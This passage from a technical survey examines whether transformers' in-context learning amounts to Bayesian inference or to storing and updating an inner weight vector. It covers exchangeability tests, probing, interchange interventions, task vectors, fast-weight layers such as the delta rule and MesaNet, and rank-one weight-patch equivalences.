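There is some evidence that language models do compute a short summary for coin flips. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, studied Qwen2.5-7B. A linear readout of its activations recovered the number of ones so far and the length of the sequence almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.9998), and the proportion of ones less well ($R^2$ = 0.90). They also copied part of the activations from one prompt into another with different counts. This moved the gap between the scores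 of the two answers about 85 to 88 per cent of the way to its value in the first prompt, whereas copying random parts had almost no effect. Later steps in the model evidently use something that varies with the counts, although the copied part may contain other quantities too.

### Tests on language models

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a language model infers a hidden concept shared by the examples in its prompt. This concept is a parameter of de Finetti's kind, fixed and unknown, and the examples only change how probable each concept is. The networks they trained on synthetic text learned in context but were sensitive to the order of the examples.

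Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, point out that any model whose predictions are exchangeable already defines a Bayesian model, even if no hidden concept is built in. They call this observation tautological and credit it to de Finetti. Exchangeability need only hold between whole examples, such as pairs of questions and answers, not between the words within them. Ordinary transformers aren't exchangeable because they receive information about each token's position. Ye and Namkoong tried to make them exchangeable by shuffling the training data, penalising order-dependence and restricting which positions attention can use. The restriction on attention worked best.

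Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the *martingale property*. It requires that a model's prediction stay the same on average when data the model generated are added to its context. In the urn example, the probability of drawing red after one red is $\frac23$. It rises to $\frac34$ if the next ball is red and falls to $\frac12$ if it is black. The average is $\frac23\cdot\frac34+\frac13\cdot\frac12=\frac23$, as before.

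They had six models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4, continue sequences of coin flips, and compared the results with Bayesian learning under a uniform prior, which is the urn's rule. After 50 observed flips, most models stayed within the expected range for continuations of 25 flips, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three biases. The models left the range more often when the continuations were 100 flips long. With numbers from a normal distribution, all the models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a task that described symptoms and diseases in ordinary language.

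Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are weak evidence for this because, as they note, a model might have a small chance of departing from the task at each step. A 1 per cent chance per step gives a 63 per cent chance of departing at least once in 100 steps. The failures on normally distributed numbers are stronger evidence because those continuations were only half as long as the observed data. Together, the results rule out exact Bayesian learning on exchangeable data by these models, most of which are now several years old.

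The test only works if a model can generate the data it would learn from. A regression transformer that predicts outputs but not inputs can't do this. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) addresses the same problem in a transformer that chooses actions, and introduces two variants that can generate their own continuations.

Later studies of coin flips have mixed results. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, attribute most deviations to poor priors rather than faulty updating. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 flips one at a time and compared their predictions with the urn's rule. Smaller models often stayed too close to $\frac12$, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. A different prior could explain poor early predictions, but if the prior allows for every bias, a Bayesian's predictions must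 eventually approach the observed frequency.

Researchers who control the training data get a much closer match. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on draws with replacement from a set of urns. Depending on the number of urns and how long it was trained, a network predicted either like a Bayesian who considers only the training urns or like one who allows for every possible urn. The second kind of Bayesian adds a constant to each colour's count, as in the Pólya urn's rule. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training without examining their weights. This shows that behaviour can reveal a lot about a network's prior, but it isn't evidence that the network stores one.

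### What order-dependence does to the guarantee

If reordering the examples changes a model's predictions, de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply to it. Chlon and colleagues accept this but argue that the violation can have a small effect, which they measure as the number of extra bits the model needs, compared with a Bayesian, to encode the next outcome. For an unordered set of examples, the average number of extra bits when using a single order equals the number when averaging the predictions over all orders, plus a penalty for order-dependence. In small transformers that they trained on coin flips, the averaged predictions needed about 0.002 extra bits per flip, and the worst order they sampled needed 0.005 to 0.01.

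When Chlon and colleagues mixed 1 per cent random guessing into Qwen2.5-7B's predictions, the model needed only 0.02 extra bits for the next flip after seeing 256 flips. This is weak evidence about the learning rule because, as they acknowledge, any sensible rule makes nearly the same prediction after so many flips. After four flips, the model's order-averaged predictions were much closer to the Bayesian's than to the running proportion of ones. But the running proportion is a weak comparison, because after four zeros it assigns zero probability to a one. Such comparisons support the claim that the model predicts as if it were a Bayesian learner, but the theorem's guarantee of a parameter doesn't follow from them.

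Removing order-dependence doesn't by itself restore the guarantee either. Chlon and colleagues found that small transformers without positional information gave the same prediction for every order of the context, and described this as exact exchangeability. But this invariance satisfies only one of Fortini and Petrone's two conditions, since the next two outcomes might still be more probable in one order than in the other. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a method meant to bring predictions closer to exchangeability, which encourages permutation-invariant generation and filters out continuations that look non-Bayesian.

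Some order-dependent rules also imply a parameter, by a weaker theorem. If a rule has the martingale property, its predictions converge and later data become approximately exchangeable. Fortini and Petrone show this for online gradient descent on a classification problem, with a learning rate of $1/n$ at the $n$th example. When each label is drawn from the algorithm's own prediction, the weight vector converges to a random limit. This limit plays the role of de Finetti's $b$, and the weight vector at each step is the limit's expected value given the data so far.

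A weaker form of exchangeability requires two orderings of a sequence to be equally probable only if they have the same first outcome and the same number of each transition. For example, "red, red, black, red" and "red, black, red, red" must be equally probable. If such a sequence keeps returning to its first outcome, it is a mixture of Markov chains, and the parameter is a table of transition probabilities. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) extends this to transformers whose predictions depend on the last $k$ outcomes as well as on the transition counts. This suits language better than full exchangeability because word order matters.

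Without any such symmetry, predictions imply only that a minimal state exists. Every learning rule has one, and it may be the entire dataset in its original order, so its existence restricts the rule too little to be interesting.

None of this shows whether a network stores a parameter. A program that keeps $w$ in memory and runs online gradient descent with a learning rate of $0.5$ gives $w=2.5$ after the examples $(1,2)$ and $(1,4)$, but $w=2$ if they come in the opposite order. It therefore fails the test for exchangeability, even though $w$ is the only thing it stores between examples. The Pólya urn passes the test without storing $b$.

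## Whether trained models store and use an inner weight vector

Researchers can't tell from a regression transformer's predictions whether it stores a weight vector. They have to look for the vector in the model's activations and check that later layers use it.

Akyürek and colleagues tried to read the weight vector out of a transformer trained on linear regression in four dimensions. They looked for two quantities, which they calculated from the first $n$ examples of each prompt. One was the moment vector $X^\top y$, which appears in the formulas for least squares and ridge regression and is proportional to a gradient step from zero. The other was the least-squares weight vector $w_{\text{LS}}$, or the shortest such vector when there were too few examples to determine a unique one.

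They froze the transformer and trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict the target from one layer's activations. The probe took a weighted average of the activations over up to 80 positions, with the same position weights for every prompt, and passed it through either a linear layer or a two-layer network with 512 hidden units. A low error on new prompts means the layer contains the target in a form that this kind of probe can extract.

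The probes could not accurately read either target from the input layer. The moment vector became readable at around layer 7 and $w_{\text{LS}}$ at around layer 12. In Akyürek and colleagues' constructions, gradient descent and ridge regression both compute the moment vector first, so this order does not favour either algorithm. The two-layer probe beat the linear one on both targets, so the encoding is non-linear, whereas the constructions store $w$ in entries of its own. The probes found the targets mainly at the position of the latest output $y_n$. Once there were more than four examples, they drew evenly on the outputs after the fourth. This makes sense if the data have no noise, because four examples then normally determine the vector and later ones don't change it.

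*Seeing is Believing* (2023) reports a similar finding for the smallest possible problem, with one dimension and one example, where $w$ is $y_1/x_1$. Several neurons were correlated with $w$, but no single neuron determined it, and the encoding was again non-linear.

A powerful probe might do the regression itself, regardless of what the transformer had computed. To check this, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on problems whose weight vector was always $(1,1,1,1)$, so that it could answer without learning anything from the context. They then gave it problems with random weight vectors, and the probes recovered the targets much less accurately. The original success therefore depended on what the first transformer had learned to do. The check is limited, however, because the second transformer could predict every output in training from the corresponding input alone. Training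 didn't reward it for passing the outputs on to later layers, so its probes may have lacked the data they needed.

### Readable and used

A probe shows that the activations contain information about $w$, but later layers may not use it. In the target form of gradient descent, which changes the examples' targets instead of the weight, a probe can recover $w$ even though the network never computes it. After one step on the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the token for the query $3$ contains the entry $-1.5$. A probe that divides $-1.5$ by $-3$ gets $w=0.5$, but the next layer uses only the entry and the changed targets. Division is non-linear, so a non-linear probe would do better here than a linear one. In four dimensions the probe would have to combine several tokens, but the pattern could be much like the one Akyürek and colleagues found.

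A probe with no limit on its complexity could recover $w_{\text{LS}}$ from the hidden states of almost any transformer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer with random weights almost surely maps different inputs to different hidden states, if one ignores rounding. The hidden states then determine the prompt, and the prompt determines $w_{\text{LS}}$. It is therefore more informative to ask how easily a probe can extract the vector, and a two-layer network is a fairly simple probe.

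*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. Probing addresses only the first condition. For a weight vector, misrepresentation would mean that the state encodes the wrong $w$ for a context and the network then answers every query as if that $w$ were right.

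Akyürek and colleagues also found that in eight dimensions, with fewer than eight examples, the predictions were not exactly linear in the query, although they became more linear as the number of examples grew. This is evidence against the simplest way of using a stored $w$, in which later layers multiply it by the query. It leaves open whether the network does this when it has plenty of examples.

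### Swapping a variable between two prompts

One way to find out whether a network uses a variable is an *interchange intervention*, which replaces the variable's value with its value from another prompt. Suppose the algorithm computes $w$ by least squares and then multiplies it by the query:

| Prompt | Context | Query | $w$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1), (2, 4) | 3 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
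| Source | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Base with $w$ from the source | (1, 1), (2, 4) | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The experimenter runs the network on both prompts, copies the activations that supposedly encode $w$ from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. If those activations encode $w$ and later layers use it, the answer is $6$. If later layers don't use them, the answer stays at $5.4$. An answer of $20$ would mean that the copied activations contained the source run's finished answer, which is why the two prompts need different queries.

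*Causal abstraction* is the general theory behind such tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for research on the insides of networks, which should keep that research from producing "just-so" stories. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, *constructive* abstraction, therefore assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable.

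Trained networks seldom store a variable in its own dedicated neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where the objects in each pair are either the same or different. Researchers could find no group of neurons that corresponded to the relation within one pair, but after rotating the activation space they found a set of coordinates that did.

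Experimenters now usually search for such a change of coordinates, called an *alignment map*. They use the map to translate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of these between prompts, and then convert the result back into activations, so the map has to be reversible. In *distributed alignment search*, the experimenter trains the map so that as many swaps as possible have the effect the algorithm predicts. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of new swaps that produce the predicted output.

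### Maps that fit any algorithm

This method has a serious weakness if the alignment map is unrestricted. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, such a map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. These conditions include that the network turns different inputs into different hidden states and that suitable hidden states can produce every possible output. The map can then label each hidden state with the value that the algorithm's variable would have for the input that produced it. When the experimenter swaps in a different value, the reverse map can pick any hidden state that gives the required output.

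Their experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues aligned this algorithm with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million weights. With a non-linear map, the swaps were 100 per cent accurate even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps did much less well on untrained models, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

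But the non-linear maps failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data. Sutter and colleagues compare the map in their proof to extreme overfitting and suggest that the test should include generalisation. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network encodes the variable linearly, but offer no principled way to choose a map otherwise.

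Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the definition. They hold that a network implements every algorithm that some map fits to it, because the map gives full control over the network in the algorithm's terms, but that not every such fact is explanatory. In their view, a good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs, and an artificial map is unlikely to do so. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task. They think this partly justifies preferring linear maps, but they expect the right restriction to depend on the network and the task.

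Requiring the map to generalise helps, but it still leaves some freedom in how a weight vector is read from the network. In the target form, one step on $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ gives targets of $1.5$ and $3$ and a query entry of $-1.5$. Dividing the query entry by $-3$ gives $w=0.5$, and adding $w x_i$ to each target recovers the original $2$ and $4$. This map is reversible. If an experimenter sets $w$ to $1$ in the new coordinates, the reverse map gives targets of $1$ and $2$ and a query entry of $-3$, and the network then continues exactly as gradient descent from $w=1$ would. The same short formula works for every one-dimensional prompt with a nonzero query, so testing on new data would not rule it out. By the definition that Geiger and colleagues accept, this network has a variable $w$, although it is the standard example of gradient descent without a stored weight.

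One could reply that the storage claim should allow only linear maps, which would exclude this one because it divides by the query. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps for a related purpose and also limits how much they can stretch a vector. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that only distinguishes two kinds of input and another that only pushes the output one way or the other. A swap along the combined direction then makes the network appear to use the distinction to choose its output.

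They found a plausible case of this in Llama-3.1-8B's two-digit addition. Researchers had proposed that the model computes whether to carry a one. Using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, they swapped this carry value between sums, and the tens digit changed as expected. For example, with the value from $18+11$, which has no carry, the model answered $27+64$ with $81$ instead of $91$. Yet removing both coordinates from the activations lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1 per cent. The small drop is not conclusive, because a network can sometimes compensate for missing parts, but it is hard to reconcile with the model normally relying on those coordinates to carry.

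An experimenter could make the same mistake with a regression network. One direction might distinguish steep-slope contexts from shallow-slope ones, while an unrelated direction scales the output. A map that combined the two directions could make the answers to all queries rise together, as a larger $w$ would.

The vector that Akyürek and colleagues found is therefore hard to assess. A linear map may miss much of it, and a flexible map might create the variable it was supposed to find. The non-linear encoding is compatible with the storage claim, because every transformer layer contains an MLP, which is much like the two-layer probe and could decode the vector in the same way. But the probing experiment included no swaps, so it supports only the claim that the network computes something from which $w$ is fairly easy to recover. Swaps would be much better evidence if the map also worked for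 weights and queries outside its training range and failed on an untrained network. Removing the encoded vector should then ruin the predictions.

The problem disappears if the task requires the network to output the vector. In *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, each estimate of $w$ occupies dimensions of the token vectors that are separate from the data, so the experimenter knows where it is.

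### Task vectors and function vectors

In language models, the nearest thing to an inner parameter is a *task vector*. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that the early layers compress the examples in a prompt into one vector, which the later layers apply to the query. In their account, the early layers compute $F$ and the later layers compute $g$ in the parametric description $g(F(D),x)$.

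To test it, they gave a model several examples of a task, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a dummy query and an arrow. They saved the activation at the arrow in a middle layer. Then they gave the model a new query with no examples and overwrote the activation at its arrow with the saved one. Because the dummy query differed from the new one, the saved activation could not simply contain the answer. Across 18 tasks and models with up to 30 billion weights, the models retained about 80 to 90 per cent of their accuracy with examples. Without examples or a saved vector, accuracy was only 10 to 20 per cent. When the prompt contained examples of one task and the saved vector came from another, the models mostly performed the vector's task.

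Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. In prompts with shuffled example answers, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much this restored the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, they summed the average outputs of the ten most effective heads to get a *function vector*. Adding this vector to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from about 6 to about 58 per cent. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, review later work by Yin and Steinhardt, which found that in-context learning in larger language models depends mainly on such heads. Induction heads, which copy patterns, may be a precursor to them during training.

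These experiments are good evidence that language models store and use a vector that depends on the examples. Changing the vector changes the answers to many queries in the expected way, which is evidence of use that probing can't provide. It is less clear that the vector is like $w$. The models had already learned many of the tasks in training, such as naming the capitals of countries, so the vector may only select a learned function without containing the function itself.

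Gibson and colleagues found such a division in their small transformers. In networks that had memorised a fixed set of Markov chains, early layers pooled the prompt into a representation of the chain, and later layers used it to retrieve that chain's transition probabilities. Networks that estimated the probabilities from the prompt instead looked for earlier occurrences of the current state and averaged over what had followed, without first summarising the chain. The task vector therefore appeared in the networks that recognised a task but not in those that learned one from the prompt. This link isn't necessary, since a simplified version of the pooling circuit could also generalise under some conditions.

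*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) examines an intermediate case, regression problems in which only some of the weights are nonzero. A network that identifies the relevant coordinates can do a smaller regression on those alone. The network's errors shifted from the level of regression on all the coordinates to that of regression on only the relevant ones, and its representations of the tasks changed along with them. Such a representation could specify which coordinates matter without containing their weights.

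A further complication is that experimenters compute some of these vectors themselves. *Emergence and Effectiveness* averages activations over several prompts before patching them in. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) describes summing the activations at every token of a prompt, with larger weights for later tokens, and using the resulting vector at a placeholder token in Llama-3.1-8B. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) averages over tokens to approximate implicit weight updates, which would otherwise need recomputing for every token. If a model responds correctly to such a vector, its later layers can use it, but the model may never form that vector when it reads an ordinary prompt.

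None of these experiments supports gradient descent in particular. A network could produce a task vector in one pass, by averaging over the examples or by recognising the task from the first one. An experiment would also have to show that the vector changes from layer to layer, or from example to example, in the direction that reduces an error.

### Forcing the context through a vector

If good in-context learning depended on an inner parameter, a network that had to use one should do better than one that didn't. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* The query in an ordinary transformer can attend directly to the examples, so they built a version in which one part of the network compressed the examples into a short vector and another part received only that vector and the query. This bottleneck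 ruled out shortcuts such as copying the output of a similar example.

The two kinds of network performed about equally well on a range of tasks, and the bottleneck did not generally help with data unlike the training data. It did lead the network to extract the right quantities, such as the weights of a linear function, but the part that made the predictions failed to use them reliably on unfamiliar data.

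Networks without the bottleneck were just as accurate, which is evidence against inferring a stored parameter from accurate predictions. The results also show that implementing the algorithm requires using the right vector correctly as well as storing it. A network could store the right vector in its usual range and still generalise badly because it had learned only to approximate multiplying $w$ by the query.

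### Layers with a weight matrix by design

In some architectures, nobody has to search for the inner parameter, because the designers put it there. The oldest idea of this kind is *fast weights*, a matrix that the network rewrites as it reads. In linear attention, as Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) describe it in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, each token supplies a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, which change a matrix $S$ before the layer applies it to the query vector $q_t$:

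$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad \text{output} = S_t q_t .$$

This rule adds each new pair without checking what $S$ already predicts for the key. They proposed replacing it with the *delta rule*, which adds only the error:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

This is exactly one step of online gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$, with learning rate $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ give $0.92$, as in the earlier construction that uses one example at a time.

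Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) generalised the idea in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*. The state that a *test-time training* layer carries from token to token is the set of weights of a small model, either linear or a two-layer network. The layer updates these inner weights by gradient descent even when the language model is in use and its ordinary weights are fixed. The two-layer network's predictions are not linear in the inner weights, so the trick of changing the targets can't reproduce the updates exactly.

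*MesaNet* (2025), by a group that includes von Oswald, replaces the single gradient step with the best possible solution. At each token, its layer solves a ridge regression over all the keys and values so far, apart from a mechanism for gradually forgetting old ones. It keeps two matrices, $G=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ and $H=\sum_i k_i k_i^\top$, and its output is

$$G\,(H+\Lambda)^{-1} q ,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the ridge penalty. In language models with up to about a billion weights, this gave better predictions than earlier recurrent designs, especially on tasks with long contexts, but it needed more computation for each token.

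The layer can compute its output without forming the fitted weight matrix $G(H+\Lambda)^{-1}$. It solves for $z=(H+\Lambda)^{-1}q$ with conjugate gradients, an iterative method, and then computes $Gz$. With the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and a penalty of $1$, $G$ is $10$ and $H$ is $5$. For the query $3$, the layer solves $6z=3$, gets $z=0.5$ and outputs $5$. The ridge weight is about $1.67$, but the layer never computes it. The layer stores $G$ and $H$, the summary that a least-squares learner needs to take in further examples.

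| Layer | What it carries forward | Values after (1, 2) and (2, 4) | Output for query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, scaled by 0.05 | $S$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Delta rule, $\beta=0.1$ | $S$ | 0.92 | 2.76 |
| MesaNet's layer, penalty 1, no forgetting | $G$ and $H$ | 10 and 5 | 5 |

These layers have an inner parameter by design, and some also update it by gradient descent by design, but the parameter isn't necessarily the $w$ of the task in the prompt. The inner loss measures how well $S$ predicts values from keys, and training determines which aspects of a token go into each. $S$ would be the weight vector of a regression problem only if training made the keys represent the inputs and the values represent the outputs. A language model also has many such layers, each with its own matrices.

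### The same layer with and without a stored matrix

The word "stored" is also hard to apply to linear attention, because whether a program forms the matrix $S$ depends on the order of multiplication. The *recurrent* form reads the tokens one at a time and keeps $S$. The *parallel* form multiplies the query by every key first, as in the kernel form of gradient descent, and never forms $S$. Both forms use the same model weights and give the same outputs, apart from rounding. Engineers often train with a parallel or partly parallel form, because it suits their hardware, and generate text with the recurrent form, because $S$ stays the same size as the text grows. The same trained model may therefore hold $S$ in memory during one run but not another.

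This is true even of the delta rule, whose updates are gradient descent by design. A program can compute the answer without ever forming the matrix. It keeps one coefficient for each example, here $0.1\times 2=0.2$ and $0.1\times 3.6=0.36$, and computes the answer as $0.2\times 3+0.36\times 6=2.76$.

One response is that storage is a property of the running program, so the question has no answer for a trained model alone. That seems right if "stored" means held in one place in memory that can be overwritten. Doubling $S$ in the recurrent program doubles the answers to all later queries. The parallel program has no $S$, so an experimenter has to double both values instead, from $2$ and $4$ to $4$ and $8$.

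But in both programs, once the context is complete, the examples affect the layer's answers to later queries only through $S$. Two contexts with the same $S$ therefore give the same answers, even if the program keeps all their keys and values. This is a property of the function the layer computes, however it is run, and a nearest-neighbour rule lacks it. In this sense, the layer can reasonably be said to have an inner parameter, although only the recurrent program stores it.

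The choice of program matters less for the network that Akyürek and colleagues probed. The order in which a program does the multiplications inside a layer doesn't change the vectors passed to the next layer, so whether those vectors encode $w$, and whether later layers use it, depends on the trained model itself. Their network also uses softmax attention, whose exponential scores correspond to infinitely many features. In general, no matrix of fixed size can exactly replace the keys and values, so a program that runs such a layer exactly has to keep or recompute them.

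## Rewriting the effect of any context as a weight update

The softmax is what keeps a language model's attention from reducing to a single matrix, and Dai and colleagues began by leaving it out. Without it, an attention head's output for a query vector $q$ is a plain sum over tokens. The sum splits into a part from the examples and a part from the query's own text, such as the film review that the model has to classify:

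$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{query text}} v_j\,(k_j^\top q)\;+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{examples}} v_i\,(k_i^\top q)\;=\;(W_0+\Delta W)\,q .$$

Here $W_0=\sum_j v_j k_j^\top$ comes from the query text and $\Delta W=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ from the examples. Without examples the output would be $W_0q$, so the examples have the same effect as changing a weight matrix from $W_0$ to $W_0+\Delta W$. (Neither matrix is part of the model weights. The head computes both from the prompt.)

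Gradient descent changes a linear layer's weights by adding a matrix of the same form, $\sum_i e_i x_i^\top$, where $x_i$ is an input and the error signal $e_i$ is the gradient at the layer's output multiplied by minus the learning rate. Dai and colleagues matched the keys with the inputs and the values with the error signals, and called the values "meta-gradients". They describe GPT as computing meta-gradients from the examples and applying them to itself through attention.

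Dai and colleagues' algebra is correct for attention without a softmax, and they acknowledge that the real mechanism may be more complex. Calling the values "meta-gradients" is harder to justify. An error signal depends on a target and on the layer's current output, and it goes to zero when the layer gets the example right. A value is a fixed matrix times a token's vector, so even a comma in the prompt contributes a "meta-gradient". The values in von Oswald and colleagues' construction are errors, but only because the weights were chosen to make them so, whereas Dai and colleagues' derivation works for any weights.

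### The same rewriting with the softmax left in

Dherin and colleagues found a rewriting that works for any kind of attention, by putting the weight change in the next layer. In a transformer block, the MLP comes after attention and starts by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output at the query's position without the context, and $a_C$ the output with it. If the MLP has no other input, the context affects the rest of the block only through $Wa_C$. We therefore need a change $M$ that produces the same vector from $a$:

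$$(W+M)\,a = W a_C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad M a = W(a_C-a).$$

One solution is

$$M=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

because $a^\top a=\lVert a\rVert^2$ cancels the denominator. This matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The theorem adds that it is the smallest solution, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and that it has no effect on any vector at right angles to $a$. The only condition is that $a$ isn't zero.

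The derivation requires attention only to give one output with the context and another without it. The theorem therefore also holds for recurrent networks, prompts that contain no examples, and networks with random weights, as Dherin and colleagues point out.

In a real transformer, a skip connection carries part of the attention output around the MLP, and a change to the block's last bias vector compensates for this. Each block needs its own patch. When a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression was patched this way, its output without the context matched the original's output with the context to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position and to the usual placement of normalisation layers. Its general formula contains only $W$ and the MLP's full input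 with and without the context.

Google's Gemma models have no bias vectors, and their MLPs start with two matrices instead of one. Goldwaser and colleagues proved that rank-one patches to both matrices, plus a change to a scaling vector at the end of the block, reproduce the context's effect exactly. They tested this on the one-billion-weight Gemma 3, using a prompt that asked for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. The original model was given the prompt, while the patched model instead received new patches before every token, which carried the effect of the prompt and the words written so far. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two models chose the same token every time. In a common 16-bit format, they agreed on 87.5 per cent of tokens, and a numerically more stable version of the patch raised this to 100 per cent. The method also worked with an image in the prompt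 and on another model, Falcon-7B.

This tests the algebra and the rounding, and could hardly have revealed anything about how Gemma learns. The procedure first runs the original model with the full context and records every layer's output, then calculates patches that reproduce those outputs. Dherin and colleagues call the patched run a "different computation", one that the hardware never performs. Goldwaser and colleagues say that the existence of a patch doesn't imply that the transformer executes a learning algorithm of this kind. Both results are equivalence claims in the sense defined earlier, and neither group presents them as more than that.

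### Two queries, two patches

Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix. For one query, the context moves the attention output from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. For another, it moves the output from $(0,1)$ to $(0,2)$. The formula gives the patches

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $W + M_1$ maps $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, as it should. But $M_1$ times $(0,1)$ is zero, so the second query gets the same answer as it would with no context. Likewise, adding $M_2$ has no effect on the answer to the first query.

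A fine-tuned model answers every query with the same weights. In a parametric description, $w=F(D)$ depends on the data alone, and the query comes in only afterwards. The patch depends on both the data and the query, so the theorem doesn't supply such a parameter. The matrix $\Delta W$ of Dai and colleagues is closer to one, because the keys and values of the examples don't depend on the query that follows them. They obtain this matrix by dropping the softmax.

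Part of the query-dependence comes from the decision to take the smallest patch. Any matrix whose first column is $(0,1)$ works for the first query, whatever its second column is. One such matrix is

$$M_3=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which also has rank one and works for both queries. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many updates would reproduce the model's outputs. They chose rank-one patches spread over all the layers because these are small and easy to interpret, which is reasonable but is a choice by the researcher.

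Even with a free choice of patch, there may be none that fits every query. Suppose the context moves a third query's output from $(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$. $M_3$ gives $(1,3)$, and no other matrix fits all three queries, because the first two determine both columns. Adding the constant vector $(0,1)$ would work for all three, because the context moves each output by that amount. It would fail for a fourth query whose output the context moved differently.

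### Building one reusable patch

The natural compromise is a single patch that fits many queries approximately. *Transmuting prompts into weights* computes two of these for each layer. The first is a vector, the average of the shifts $a_C-a$ over a set of sample inputs. The second is the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert M a_i-W\delta_i\rVert^2,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the shift for input $i$. For the three queries above, the second row of this matrix is $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$. It produces shifts of $\tfrac23$, $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac43$ where each should be $1$, while the average vector is exactly right. The minimising matrix is unique only if the vectors $a_i$ span the whole space, which the five or ten sample inputs used in most of the experiments are unlikely to do in a language model. Several matrices may then fit the samples equally well and disagree about everything else.

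The contexts in these tests were instructions or new facts, and the model was Gemma 3 with one billion weights.

| Content of the context | Score with context, % | Score with patch only, % |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Translate a French word into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| A dictionary of 32 invented entries | 100 | 91 |

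The dictionary is the most informative of these because the model can't have known the entries beforehand. But accuracy fell from 91 to 42.7 per cent when the questions used wordings that hadn't been used to make the patch. Much of what the patch captured seems to have depended on how the questions were worded.

When the context consists of examples, the averaging approach has done worse in an independent test. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave a small Qwen model 16 word pairs for each of six tasks, such as antonyms and doubling a number. With the pairs in the prompt, the model got 89.3 per cent right. With a single rank-one patch based on Dherin and colleagues' method instead, it got 12.8 per cent overall and 0 per cent on translation and arithmetic. Skianis and Likas tuned only the patch's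 layer and scale, so a better implementation might do better. But a rank-one patch they trained on the same pairs by gradient descent reached 88.2 per cent. A fixed rank-one change can therefore do these tasks, and the difficulty is finding it. When the prompt was worded as a question and answer, even the trained patch fell to 48 per cent, while putting the examples in the prompt still gave 89 per cent.

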